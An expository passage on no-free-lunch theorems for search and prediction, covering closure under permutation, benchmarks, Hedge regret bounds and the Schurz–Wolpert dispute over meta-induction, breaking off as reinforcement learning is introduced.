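Engineers often want a design that is both strong and light, so each candidate has two values. Corne and Knowles (2003), in *No Free Lunch and Free Leftovers Theorems for Multiobjective Optimisation Problems*, confirmed that the theorem still holds in this case if each method is scored separately. Ten possible strengths and ten possible weights make 100 possible pairs, and the counting proof works for pairs just as it does for single numbers.

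The theorem holds even when we know something about what is achievable. The *Pareto front* of a problem is the set of best available trade-offs, such as the lightest design at each strength. Corne and Knowles showed that all methods also perform equally well over the set of all problems with the same Pareto front. Knowing which trade-offs exist doesn't help to find the designs that achieve them, because the same pairs of values could belong to any of the candidates.

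When tasks have several goals, however, researchers often score one method against another, for example by checking which method's designs are better. Under such a score, the methods' averages over all tasks can differ. According to McDermott, this is because every method produces every possible list of values on some task, but only one pair of methods may produce a particular pair of lists on the same task.

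This happens even with a single goal. In Radcliffe and Surry's example, the orders a, b, c and b, c, a have the same total, but the second does better on three tasks and worse on two.

Corne and Knowles proved a general result of this type, which they call the "Free Leftovers" theorem. For problems in which every candidate has a different value, each method outperforms at least one other overall, under a suitable head-to-head score. Each can beat one rival and lose to another, so the theorem doesn't make any method the best. A method can also win more tasks than it loses and still lose some, so outperforming a rival overall doesn't mean dominating it.

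Wolpert and Macready had already noticed in 1997 that one method may beat another by some amount on certain tasks while the other never wins by that much. For instance, querying in the order a, b, c beats b, c, a by two queries on one task and never loses by more than one. Wolpert has speculated that differences like this could eventually justify common practices such as choosing a learning method by cross-validation, but he doesn't have a proof.

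Memory can also matter when a search has several goals, because the search may find more good trade-offs than the system can store. Ewert and Marks mention free lunches that occur because a method without enough memory can't keep the results it needs to choose the best solution. A larger memory would then help even if the method never repeated a query.

### Continuous search spaces

Researchers disagree about whether the theorem holds when the candidates form a continuous range, such as every temperature between two limits. A continuous range allows infinitely many tasks, and there is no obvious way to count them equally. In McDermott's account of the dispute, Auger and Teytaud claimed that the theorem fails in continuous spaces. Rowe and colleagues replied that this conclusion comes from stating the problem in terms of probability, which is hard to extend to the continuous case, and they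 proved a similar theorem without using probability. Alabert and colleagues later sided with Auger and Teytaud and built on their work, but did not cite the reply. McDermott takes no side, partly because search methods in practice run on computers, which can represent only finitely many candidates. The original theorem covers such methods, so a continuous search space doesn't provide a way around it.

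## Restricted sets of tasks

No system faces every possible task. An engineer may want a method only for paper mills, and a researcher may test programs on a benchmark of a few dozen problems. Both task sets are restricted, meaning that they leave out most possible tasks. The argument from the theorem applies to a restricted set only if all methods still tie on it (premise 3). That depends on which tasks the set contains, not how many.

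### Closure under permutation

A set of tasks is *closed under permutation* if shuffling any member's values among the candidates always gives a task in the set. In the example with three candidates, shuffling the values of 001 can give 010 or 100, so the set of 001, 010 and 100 is closed. The set of 000 and 111 is also closed, since shuffling identical values changes nothing. The set of 001 and 010 is not closed, because 100 is missing.

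Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when every task in a set counts equally, all non-repeating methods have the same average on the set, under every score, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This result is known as the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem.

Closure is enough because Radcliffe and Surry built their partner tasks by relabelling, which only shuffles the original tasks, so a closed set contains the partners too. Any two methods therefore get the same scores across the set, in a different order. Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, describe this as a symmetry that has nothing to do with probability. Relabelling the candidates inside a method has the same effect on the values it gets as moving the values among the candidates without changing the method.

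To show that closure is also necessary, Igel and Toussaint construct a score that separates two methods whenever the set lacks a shuffle of one of its members. Suppose a set contains 001 but not 010. One method queries a, b, c and another queries a, c, b, and a method scores one point if its queries return 0, 0, 1 in that order. The first method scores the point on 001, but the second could score it only on 010, which isn't in the set, so their totals are 1 and 0.

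This score is artificial, since it rewards finding the good candidate last. Marshall and Hinton point out that for sets that aren't closed, the result guarantees only that at least one pair of methods differs under at least one score. That pair might not be X and X+Y, and the score might not be one that anybody cares about.

A closed set can be a tiny fraction of all tasks. Jansen's university lecture *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I* (2012) describes "needle" tasks, in which one string of bits has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0. For strings of 30 bits, there are about a billion needle tasks, one for each string, out of $2^{2^{30}}$ tasks with these two values. Shuffling the values of a needle task only moves the 1 to another string, so the set is closed and no search method has an advantage on it.

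Igel and Toussaint also give the average search time on such a set. If $r$ of the $n$ candidates are good, and they could be anywhere, every non-repeating method needs $(n+1)/(r+1)$ queries on average to find one. The 30-bit needle therefore takes about 537 million queries on average. If a mill had 99 ideal settings scattered among its 100 million, such a method would need about a million.

### Unequal weights

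The sharpened theorem gives every task in the set equal weight, but some tasks are more common than others. Igel and Toussaint showed that all methods tie exactly when tasks that are shuffles of each other are equally likely. The probabilities can otherwise be anything.

Suppose that each of the three candidates independently has the value 1 with probability 0.9. Task 111 then has probability 0.729, and task 000 has probability 0.001. All methods still tie, because tasks with the same number of 1s are equally likely. Tasks 001, 010 and 100 each have probability 0.009, and the three tasks with two 1s each have probability 0.081.

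The condition also covers cases in which the values are not independent. Suppose exactly one of the three candidates is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A bad result for one candidate then makes the other two equally more promising, so it gives no reason to query c before b.

Igel and Toussaint observe that probabilities chosen at random would satisfy the condition with probability zero, because it requires exact equalities. Even when the condition fails, the methods may differ very little. For example, if 001 has a probability of 0.010 and 010 has 0.009, the expected advantage of X+Y over X is only 0.001.

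### Why real tasks rarely form a closed set

A closed set consists of complete groups, each containing a task and all its shuffles. The three-candidate example has four groups, one for each possible number of 1s. A closed set can include or leave out each group, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ non-empty closed sets. These are about 6% of the 255 non-empty sets that the eight tasks can form.

Igel and Toussaint proved the general formula. With $n$ candidates and $k$ possible values, the share of non-empty sets that are closed is

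$$\frac{2^{\binom{n+k-1}{n}}-1}{2^{k^n}-1}.$$

With four candidates and two possible values, 31 of the 65,535 nonempty sets of tasks are closed under permutation. With eight candidates, 511 of more than $10^{77}$ sets are closed. A set of tasks picked at random is therefore almost certain not to be closed.

Real tasks are not picked at random, however, so the few closed sets could be the ones that matter in practice. Igel and Toussaint raise this possibility and reply that in most practical problems some candidates are neighbours, such as two temperatures that differ by 0.01 degrees, and that people's expectations about neighbours rule out many shuffles.

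One such expectation is a limit on steepness. Suppose costs at a mill range from 1 to 100, but a single step of either control never changes the cost by more than 5. Some shuffle of these costs puts the cheapest setting next to the most expensive one. The shuffled task breaks the limit, so it isn't in the set, and the set isn't closed. One such limit is enough for the proof, even if only one of the controls has neighbouring settings.

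Igel and Toussaint make the same argument about local minima, which are settings that cost less than all their neighbours. If half of the mill's 100 million settings cost 1 and the other half cost 2, they could alternate like the squares of a chessboard, creating 50 million local minima. Assuming that real mills never look like this means assuming a set that isn't closed.

Streeter (2003) showed in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* that the theorem also fails when tasks are restricted to those with sufficiently short descriptions.

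These arguments make it unlikely that the theorem applies exactly to paper mills, but they don't show which method is better for a mill. Igel and Toussaint write that a violated precondition ensures "the possibility of a 'Free Appetizer'", not a free lunch.

### When the addition dominates

X+Y dominates X on a set of tasks if it does better on at least one of them and worse on none, which is impossible when the set is closed.

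In the three-candidate example, the two methods perform differently only on tasks 001 and 010. Deleting 010 is enough to put X+Y ahead, since it then succeeds on 6 of the remaining 7 tasks and X succeeds on 5.

But deleting 001 instead would make X dominate X+Y by the same margin. The eight tasks form 256 sets, including the empty one, and the table sorts them by which of the two decisive tasks they contain.

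| Decisive tasks in the set | Number of sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 001 only | 64 | X+Y dominates X |
| 010 only | 64 | X dominates X+Y |
| Both | 64 | One win each, equal totals |
| Neither | 64 | Same score on every task |

The totals are therefore equal in 128 of the 256 sets. Of these, 15 are non-empty closed sets, 112 are not closed, and the remaining one is the empty set. Showing that a set of tasks isn't closed therefore doesn't show that X and X+Y differ on it. In the 128 sets where they do differ, X is ahead in half and X+Y is ahead in the other half.

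When the wins differ in size, one order can dominate on more sets than the other. In Radcliffe and Surry's example, the order b, c, a has three small wins over a, b, c and two losses, one of them large. By the same kind of count, b, c, a dominates on 56 of the 256 sets and a, b, c on only 24. If we add up the scores over all 256 sets, the two orders still tie, because each task appears in half of the sets.

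A randomly chosen set also becomes much less likely to let one method dominate another as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates, each with a value of 0 or 1, a method that queries a and c does better than one that queries a and b on 128 of the 1,024 tasks and worse on another 128. The probability that a random set contains none of the 128 losses is 1 in $2^{128}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$. So although random sets are almost never closed, they also almost never let one of these methods dominate the other. For one to dominate, something about the tasks, such as a law of physics, would have to exclude all the losses together.

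### Structure that the method fits

Wolpert makes a similar point about probabilities. Let $P(f)$ be the probability of meeting task $f$. The expected advantage of X+Y is then

$$\sum_f P(f)\,\big[s(f, X{+}Y) - s(f, X)\big].$$

Each difference in brackets depends only on the methods and is weighted by $P(f)$, which depends only on the world. The sum is large when X+Y gains on the probable tasks. Wolpert calls such a method "aligned" with the distribution, and suggests that many thousands of person-years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced methods aligned with the instances that interest researchers.

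Uneven probabilities therefore favour no method in general. Wolpert proves another no-free-lunch theorem, in which the average is over all possible distributions $P$ instead of all tasks, and again every method does equally well. In the example, the advantage of X+Y is the probability of 001 minus the probability of 010. For every distribution that makes this difference positive, exchanging the two probabilities gives one that makes it negative by the same amount, so the advantage averages to zero.

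An engineer who knows something about paper mills has no reason to give every distribution equal weight. But to defend Y, the engineer has to say what that knowledge is and how Y uses it, not just that mills have some structure.

Wallace (2021), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, similarly defends methods that look for improvements among the neighbours of a good candidate. Wallace compares such a method with blind search, which picks candidates at random from the whole space. The main condition for the method to do better is that neighbours tend to have similar values.

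This often holds when a candidate's value is a sum of many small terms. In one version of the maximum satisfiability problem, each clause involves three true-or-false variables, and the goal is to set the variables so that as few clauses as possible are violated. With 100 variables, changing one affects only about 3% of the clauses, so the total number of violated clauses usually changes little.

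Wallace's proof also requires that better candidates become rarer towards the optimum and that the search starts from a fairly good candidate. Under these conditions, a random neighbour of the current candidate is more likely to improve on it than a random candidate from the whole space. From a very poor start, searching among neighbours probably improves no faster than blind search. If we take a single satisfiability problem and add every shuffle of its values, the advantage disappears because the set is then closed under permutation.

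The advantage from a good fit can be very large. Jansen considers tasks in which the value of a bit string is a constant, plus a weight for each bit that is 1, plus a weight for each pair of bits that are both 1. A method can query the string of all 0s, every string with a single 1 and every string with two 1s. It can then find all the weights by subtraction, calculate the best string and query it. For 30 bits this takes 467 queries, although there are more than a billion strings.

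Finding the best string from the weights is an NP-hard problem, so the calculation before the last query may take very long, but only queries count in the theorem. On a task without this structure, the weights would be meaningless, and the 467th query would be no better than a guess.

### Results that partly restore the theorem

If real tasks don't form a closed set, a weaker version of the theorem may still hold for them. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, argue that no-free-lunch theorems cannot hold in realistic settings, where tasks have limited complexity. But they also prove that for every task a method solves efficiently, there are many closely related tasks on which the same method fails. They call this an "almost no free lunch" theorem.

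Jansen's lecture gives the proof. As an example, suppose a method searches the 30-bit strings, making 1,024 queries on some task $f$. Grouping the strings by their first 20 bits gives about a million blocks of 1,024 strings each. The method can visit at most 1,024 of these blocks, so some block has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being visited.

We can now change the values inside that block and give one of its strings a new best value, higher than any value of $f$. Until the method queries the block, it gets the same values as on $f$, so it behaves the same way. It therefore misses the new optimum with probability at least 1,023 in 1,024. If $f$ has 100 possible values, there are at least $100^{1023}$ ways to fill the block.

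In general, for strings of $n$ bits and $N$ possible values, a method with $2^{n/3}$ queries fails with a probability of at least $1 - 2^{-n/3}$ on at least $N^{2^{n/3}-1}$ tasks. Most of these are as disorderly as a typical shuffle. But exponentially many are nearly as simple as $f$, since it takes only about $n$ extra bits to describe a task as "$f$, except at this one string". So a complexity limit slightly above the complexity of $f$ will usually allow some tasks on which the method fails.

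This is a serious obstacle to finding one method that solves all simple tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that adding Y to X makes it worse on some tasks. The theorem shows that X+Y misses the hidden optimum, but not that X finds it. X also misses the optimum on some altered tasks, and it beats X+Y on this one only if its search happens to pass through the altered block. The theorem also scores a method by whether it finds the best candidate. A method that reliably solved $f$ will almost always still find the value that was best on $f$, which may be only slightly worse than the new best value.

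Whitley and Rowe (2008) restore exact ties by limiting the comparison to particular methods and to searches much shorter than the whole list of candidates. They call the resulting sets of tasks "focused sets", and the smallest contain two tasks.

The tasks 001 and 010 illustrate this for X and X+Y. X's two queries return 0, 0 on the first task and 0, 1 on the second, while X+Y's return the same two lists in the opposite order. The two methods therefore tie under every score, although the set isn't closed. A third method that queries b and then c finds the good candidate on both tasks and beats the other two. If 100 is added to the set, all three methods find the same number of good candidates.

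Focused sets show that a restricted set can contain an exact offset for a particular Y, but a given restricted set may not contain one. If the tasks of interest include 001 but exclude 010, the fact that the two form a focused set is no reason to expect a loss.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a short list of tasks, so it is rarely closed under permutation, and one method can dominate another on it. *No Free Lunch and Benchmarks* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Vose, 2013) studies the relation between the theorem and such lists. In practice, it is hard to know whether an advantage on the benchmark will carry over to other tasks.

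A method can be designed for a particular set of problems. Valsecchi and Vanneschi (2008) proposed a technique for doing this when the set isn't closed. The resulting methods performed better on average than a genetic algorithm on the same problems, as the researchers expected, because they had designed each method for its set. A result like this is a real gain on those problems but weak evidence about any others.

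Wolpert illustrates the gap between past and future tasks with two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design a search method for every task they are given. Smith's methods have usually beaten Jones's so far. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will start to win. If every possible pattern of future results counts equally, the two observers are right equally often, even if Jones always uses random search.

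Hardly anyone would bet on Jones. Wolpert accepts this and notes that scientists constantly assume that success on hidden test data will continue, as when they hold contests to find the best learning method. They debate most other assumptions about which patterns are likely, but not this one, and nobody has managed to state it precisely. A benchmark result is therefore evidence for Y to the extent that future tasks resemble those in the benchmark, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do or don't.

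Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested how the choice of tasks affects such comparisons. The study covers all 16 tasks that assign a value of 0 or 1 to each of four candidates, and all 24 fixed orders in which a method can query the candidates. An order's score is the number of queries it needs to find a 0, and a task without a 0 counts as four queries.

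Each of the 24 orders needs exactly 30 queries in total, as the theorem requires. Sroka also converts the counts to an efficiency between 0 and 1, where 1 means success on the first query. The average is 0.71 for every order. On a single task, the orders can differ by the maximum possible amount. If only the second candidate is 0, an order that begins with it needs one query and an order that ends with it needs four.

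Sroka then made two new benchmarks by adding and subtracting the original tasks, leaving out the two tasks in which all values are the same. Average efficiency fell by 0.33 on one new benchmark and by 0.34 on the other. An analysis of variance gave a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ for the differences between the three benchmarks. Sroka concludes that such operations can lead to local violations of the theorem even within a closed set.

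The numbers don't support this conclusion. Under the theorem, all methods have the same average performance on a closed set, but one set can still be harder than another, so a difference between the averages of two benchmarks can't contradict the theorem.

The study's scoring of combined tasks is also flawed. Adding the tasks 0010 and 1001 gives 1011, which is already one of the original 16. Sroka reports that one search order needs four queries on 1011 but three on the sum, although they are the same task. The three comes from adding the order's counts for the two parts, one query on 0010 and two on 1001, and no search of the combined task could produce it.

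The study's simulations on larger problems are more informative. They sample three kinds of task: balanced, with about as many 0s as 1s; unbalanced, with at least 91% of the values the same; and symmetric, where a candidate's value depends only on the number of 1s in its bit string. Each order consists of four queries. The table gives the number of tasks and orders for each problem size. It also gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst order, where Sroka reports it for each kind of task.

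| Problem size | Tasks | Orders | Balanced | Unbalanced | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 6 | 15 | 6–8 | 21 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 19.4 |

For size 30, with 50 tasks and 10 orders, the gap reached 22 to 30 points. Shuffling the values of a balanced task leaves it balanced, so the set of all balanced tasks is closed under shuffling, as is the set of all unbalanced tasks. All orders must therefore tie over either complete set. Sroka takes the gaps as a challenge to the theorem's universal validity, but those found on balanced and unbalanced tasks come from testing a few tasks out of a vast number. At size 100, Sroka tested only one task of each kind.

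Symmetric tasks are different, because most shuffles destroy the symmetry. With strings of three bits there are eight candidates and 256 tasks, of which 16 are symmetric. Suppose X queries 000, 001, 010 and 100 in search of a value of 1. On a symmetric task the last three always have the same value, so two of these queries are wasted. Suppose Y changes the list to 000, 001, 011 and 111, which has one string for each possible number of 1s. X+Y then succeeds on 15 of the 16 symmetric tasks, including all 12 on which X succeeds. Over all 256 tasks, X and X+Y each succeed 240 times, so X+Y has three fewer successes than X on the 240 tasks that aren't symmetric.

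## How large the offsetting loss has to be

Even if all three premises of the argument hold, so that losses on some tasks offset any gain of X+Y over X, the theorem fixes only the total of the losses. That total may consist of many very small losses, so the strong conclusion, that the losses matter as much as the gain, doesn't follow.

For example, if X scores 0, 1 and 2 on three tasks, X+Y could get the same scores in the order 2, 0, 1. It gains 2 on one task and loses 1 on each of the other two. Each loss can be much smaller relative to the gain. If X scores 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 on 101 tasks, X+Y could gain 100 points on the first task and lose only one point on each of the others. In general, if the gains add up to $G$ and no loss is larger than $\varepsilon$, X+Y must do worse on at least $G/\varepsilon$ tasks.

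Such a trade is worthwhile only if the size of each gain and loss matters. If only passing or failing counts, reordering the scores makes X+Y fail as many tasks it used to pass as it newly passes. With a pass mark of 50, for example, X+Y now passes the first of the 101 tasks but fails the one where its score drops from 50 to 49.

### Minimax distinctions

Wolpert and Macready constructed two search methods, X and X+Y, where X+Y's largest win over X is bigger than its largest loss. Three candidates, a, b and c, each have a low, medium or high value, which makes 27 tasks. Each method makes two queries. X queries a first, then b if the value of a is low or medium, and c if it is high. X+Y queries b first, then a if the value of b is low, and c if it is medium. The example doesn't specify what X+Y does when the value of b is high, so this report assumes that it queries a. The score is 2 for finding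 a medium and a high value, 0 for a low and a medium value, and 1 for anything else.

If a is low, b is medium and c is high, X finds the low and medium values and scores 0, while X+Y finds the medium and high values and scores 2. The reverse never happens, because X+Y scores 0 in only two cases and X doesn't score 2 in either. If b is low and a is medium, X queries the same two candidates as X+Y and also scores 0. If b is medium and c is low, X can't find both a medium and a high value, whatever the value of a. The differences over all 27 tasks are as follows.

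| Score of X+Y minus score of X | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| +2 | 1 |
| +1 | 3 |
| 0 | 18 |
| −1 | 5 |

The gains and the losses each add up to 5, as the theorem requires, but the largest gain is twice the largest loss. Wolpert and Macready call such a difference a "head-to-head minimax" distinction. They proved that such distinctions can't arise if the two methods never query the same candidate. In 1997 they didn't know how common the distinctions were among other pairs of methods.

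### Following the best adviser so far

In prediction, the gains on some tasks and the losses on others can differ far more in size. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 1,000 outcomes, each 0 or 1, one at a time. X follows a prediction method called adviser A. Y adds adviser B and a rule for choosing between the two. Both advisers use only the earlier outcomes, so X and X+Y each make 500 mistakes on average if all $2^{1000}$ sequences count equally.

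The obvious rule is to follow whichever adviser has made fewer mistakes so far. This works well if one adviser takes the lead and keeps it, but *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2019) explains how it can fail badly. Suppose A always predicts 0, B always predicts 1, and the rule follows A when they are tied. If the sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, the rule is wrong in every round. After 1,000 rounds it has made 1,000 mistakes, while each adviser has made 500.

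The remedy is to spread the risk. The Hedge algorithm, a relative of an older method called weighted majority, gives each adviser a weight that shrinks with every mistake. It then follows an adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If adviser $i$ has made $L_i$ mistakes so far, the probability of following it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ determines how much Hedge lowers an adviser's weight after a mistake. For two advisers and 1,000 rounds, a good choice is about 0.074, which cuts the weight by about 7% per mistake. If A is always wrong and B is always right, Hedge follows B with 90% probability after 30 rounds and 99% after 62.

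The *regret* of a predictor is how much worse it has done than the best of the methods it could have followed. Freund and Schapire proved that with $K$ advisers and $T$ rounds, the expected regret of Hedge is never more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}},$$

as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) recounts. For two advisers and 1,000 rounds, this is about 19 mistakes. The limit applies to every sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence comes from.

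The proof follows the sum of the weights before division, $W = \sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}$. At the start no adviser has made a mistake, so $W = K$. Whenever Hedge has a high chance of being wrong, advisers with a large share of the weight are wrong, so $W$ falls sharply. A standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma makes this precise. If Hedge's expected number of mistakes over all $T$ rounds is $H$, then at the end

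$$W \;\le\; K\,e^{-\eta H + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

But $W$ can't be smaller than the weight of the best adviser, $e^{-\eta L_{\min}}$. Combining the two facts and taking logarithms gives

$$H - L_{\min} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large if Hedge learns too slowly, and the second is large if it adjusts too much after each loss. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$ makes the terms equal and gives the limit above. *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out that the limit also holds when losses can be any number between 0 and 1, not only 0 or 1.

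If A is wrong in every round and B is right in every round, Hedge makes about 10 mistakes on average and X makes 1,000, so X+Y makes about 990 fewer mistakes than X. On the alternating sequence where the obvious rule failed, Hedge makes about 509 mistakes, 9 more than either adviser. On any sequence, Hedge makes at most 19 more mistakes than X.

These figures are averages over Hedge's random choices, so the regret in a single run can be higher. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) gives a limit for the actual number of mistakes, and in this example the regret stays below 67 with a probability of at least 99%. The chosen learning rate depends on knowing the number of rounds in advance, but a version of Hedge that lowers its learning rate as it goes doesn't. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), that version's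 expected regret is at most $\sqrt{T \ln K}$, or about 26 mistakes here.

### How this fits with equal averages

Hedge still averages 500 mistakes over all sequences, as X does. A four-round example shows how its gains and losses cancel. In it, X always predicts 0, and X+Y is a version of Hedge that chooses between two advisers, "always 0" and "always 1", and halves an adviser's weight after each mistake.

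| Number of 1s in the sequence | Number of sequences | Mistakes of X | Expected mistakes of X+Y (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.14 |
| Average over all 16 sequences | | 2 | 2 |

X+Y makes more mistakes than X on 11 sequences, by at most 1.14, and fewer on 5 sequences, by up to 2.86. As sequences get longer, the largest gains become much larger than the largest losses, but such gains also become rarer. With 1,000 rounds, one of the two constant advisers makes fewer than 450 mistakes on only about 0.14% of sequences. On the rest, neither adviser is much better than a coin toss, so using Hedge can bring little improvement.

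Equal averages also limit how small the losses can be. Averaged over all sequences of 1,000 outcomes, the better of the two constant advisers makes 487.4 mistakes, because the better one is chosen for each sequence after its outcomes are known. Every predictor that sees only past outcomes averages 500 mistakes. Its average regret is therefore 12.6 mistakes, so no such predictor can guarantee a regret below 12.6 on every sequence.

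A 1965 result by Thomas Cover implies that some predictor achieves exactly this figure. *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (2016) explains the result in terms of choosing how many mistakes to tolerate on each sequence. If changing one outcome never changes the tolerated number by more than one, then a predictor with exactly these expected numbers of mistakes exists if and only if they average half the number of rounds over all sequences. One can choose to tolerate 12.6 more mistakes than the better constant adviser makes. This number averages 500, so some predictor makes exactly 12.6 more mistakes in expectation than the better adviser on every sequence. Compared with "always 0", its expected number of mistakes is never more than 12.6 higher and can be up to 987.4 lower.

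Equal averages therefore allow a gain on one sequence that is 78 times the largest loss on any other. The ratio grows with the number of rounds. Over a million rounds with two advisers, Hedge's regret is at most 589 mistakes, or 0.06% of the rounds, while it can make nearly a million fewer mistakes than the worse adviser. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of $T$ on every sequence, though a more aggressive rule can do better on easy ones.

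Other scores allow even smaller losses. Suppose each adviser states a probability for each outcome, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg describes a predictor that starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes's rule. The probability it gives to the whole sequence is at least $1/K$ times the probability the best adviser gives it. Its total regret is therefore at most $\ln K$, or 0.69 for two advisers, however many rounds there are. But under this score, methods can differ in their averages over all sequences, so this small loss doesn't have to offset anything.

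### The dispute over meta-induction

These results have led to a dispute about David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that the past success of induction can't justify relying on it in future, because that inference already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Schurz believes that *meta-induction*, his term for weighting methods by their track records, offers a solution.

Schurz's argument has two steps. First, meta-induction provably never does much worse than the best method available to it, whatever the world is like. Second, inductive methods, such as those of science, have the best record so far. Meta-induction therefore favours them now, which according to Schurz gives a non-circular justification for using them.

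Schurz (2016) noted in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* that the guarantee seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem. In the long run, regret per round shrinks to zero, so meta-induction's error rate ends up no higher than that of "always 0" on any infinite sequence, and lower on some. Meta-induction therefore seems to dominate "always 0", which the theorem should rule out.

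Schurz answers that giving every sequence the same probability makes the outcomes behave like tosses of a fair coin. The infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better in the long run then have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the average. But they can still occur, and one of them consists entirely of 1s. So even the weak conclusion can fail over infinitely many rounds if the score is the long-run error rate.

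Schurz concedes that meta-induction has a small regret over a finite number of rounds but argues that this is acceptable. Meta-induction does well when there is a regularity that one of its methods can exploit, and avoids large losses when there is none. Schurz cites computer simulations by Schurz and Thorn as demonstrating both advantages.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the regret results and explains them as head-to-head distinctions. The theorem compares two methods' average errors, each calculated separately, while regret compares the methods on the same sequence, where their errors may be correlated. Wolpert therefore sees no contradiction between the theorem and the regret results, but he denies that meta-induction solves Hume's problem.

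One reason is that the guarantee doesn't help predict the next outcome, because past success is no guide when all sequences count equally. Wolpert and Macready proved something similar for search. After running two methods for a while on any single task, a searcher can continue with the one that has found the better value or with the other. Both choices do equally well when averaged over all pairs of methods that could have produced the results so far.

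Hedge's regret is guaranteed to stay small even on sequences where an adviser's past success doesn't predict its future success. This is because when the leading adviser starts to fail, Hedge makes mistakes too, but so does the adviser its regret is measured against.

Wolpert also gives an example in which choosing a learning method by its track record does worse than chance. One method predicts the output that was more common in the training data, and another predicts the less common one. A researcher can choose between them by cross-validation or by its opposite, anti-cross-validation. If the output is 1 for every input in the training data and 0 for every other input, cross-validation picks the first method and is wrong about every new input, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and is right every time. Wolpert concludes that no method can be sure to succeed whenever some method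 does.

Schurz replies that the guarantee covers only methods that meta-induction has access to. If anti-cross-validation were one of those methods, meta-induction would eventually follow it wherever it was best. This reply answers the example for a long series of predictions in which each outcome becomes known before the next prediction. It doesn't help someone who has to make all the new predictions at once, as in Wolpert's example, because no outcomes arrive in time to change the weights.

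They also disagree about probabilities. Schurz, like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, objects to giving every possibility the same probability. Wolpert answers with the version of the theorem that averages over all possible probability distributions. Schurz responds that this is the same assumption at a higher level. If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is

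$$\int_0^1 p\,dp = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Schurz is right about this, but the reply leaves standing Wolpert's point that unequal probabilities alone favour no particular method.

Part of the exchange rests on a misunderstanding about whether Schurz prefers a distribution in which every proportion of 1s is equally likely. Wolpert criticizes him for preferring it and objects that statistical physics relies on equally likely patterns instead. Schurz denies ever having preferred it and says that the guarantee needs no distribution at all. The choice of distribution does affect averages, though. In the example with four rounds, making the five possible numbers of 1s equally likely raises the probability of four 1s from 1/16 to 1/5. X still makes 2 mistakes on average, but the average for X+Y falls to 1.71.

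Schurz and Wolpert agree on most of the mathematics. Schurz shows that a predictor can limit its regret on every sequence, and Wolpert shows that this doesn't improve its average performance over all sequences. They disagree mainly about whether limited regret is in itself a reason to choose a method. Under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory, Wolpert says, it isn't, because a person assigns probabilities to the possible sequences and picks the method with the best expected result.

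Because Hedge's regret has a small limit, even someone who reasons this way needs only a modest belief that B might do better to favour Hedge. Suppose that with probability $p$, adviser A will be wrong and B right in all 1,000 rounds, and that otherwise Hedge makes 19 more mistakes than A, the most it can. Hedge still has a better expected result than following A if $p$ is more than about 1.9%. The uniform distribution gives that sequence, like every other, a probability of only 1 in $2^{1000}$, and few people would be that sure it won't happen.

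Wolpert also makes the practical objection that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them, whereas the guarantee assumes that the weights can change after every outcome. Having few theories lowers the limit on regret, but it also makes the guarantee less valuable, since all of the theories may be bad.

Sterkenburg judges that Schurz's argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim", with some qualifications. The argument requires the scientific method to have been far more successful than its rivals. Otherwise many weaker methods could together outweigh science and lead meta-induction to a different prediction. The argument also justifies following science only for now, because a rival could later do better and gain more weight. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) responds to the objection that the argument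 justifies predictions only for the near future.

The choice of methods to include is another difficulty. Sterkenburg argues in a follow-up paper that the guarantee would have to cover a pool of methods that grows as people think of new ones. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* mentions this among several challenges to the first step of the argument, and finds serious obstacles even if that step is granted.

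For a fixed pool, the limit on regret grows slowly as the number of methods increases. Over 1,000 rounds, it is 19 mistakes with 2 methods and 59 with 1,000. Hedge can also start with unequal weights, which allows an infinite pool, but no single limit then covers every method. The less weight a method starts with, the larger the possible regret if it turns out to be the best.

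## Agents in all computable environments

A paper mill's costs at each setting don't depend on which settings the operator tries first. But many systems act on their surroundings, and what they do now affects what they can achieve later. For such systems, a version of the argument works without averaging over tasks.

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, so it corresponds to a search method. An *environment* corresponds to a task, and gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In the examples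 here, each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the total is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

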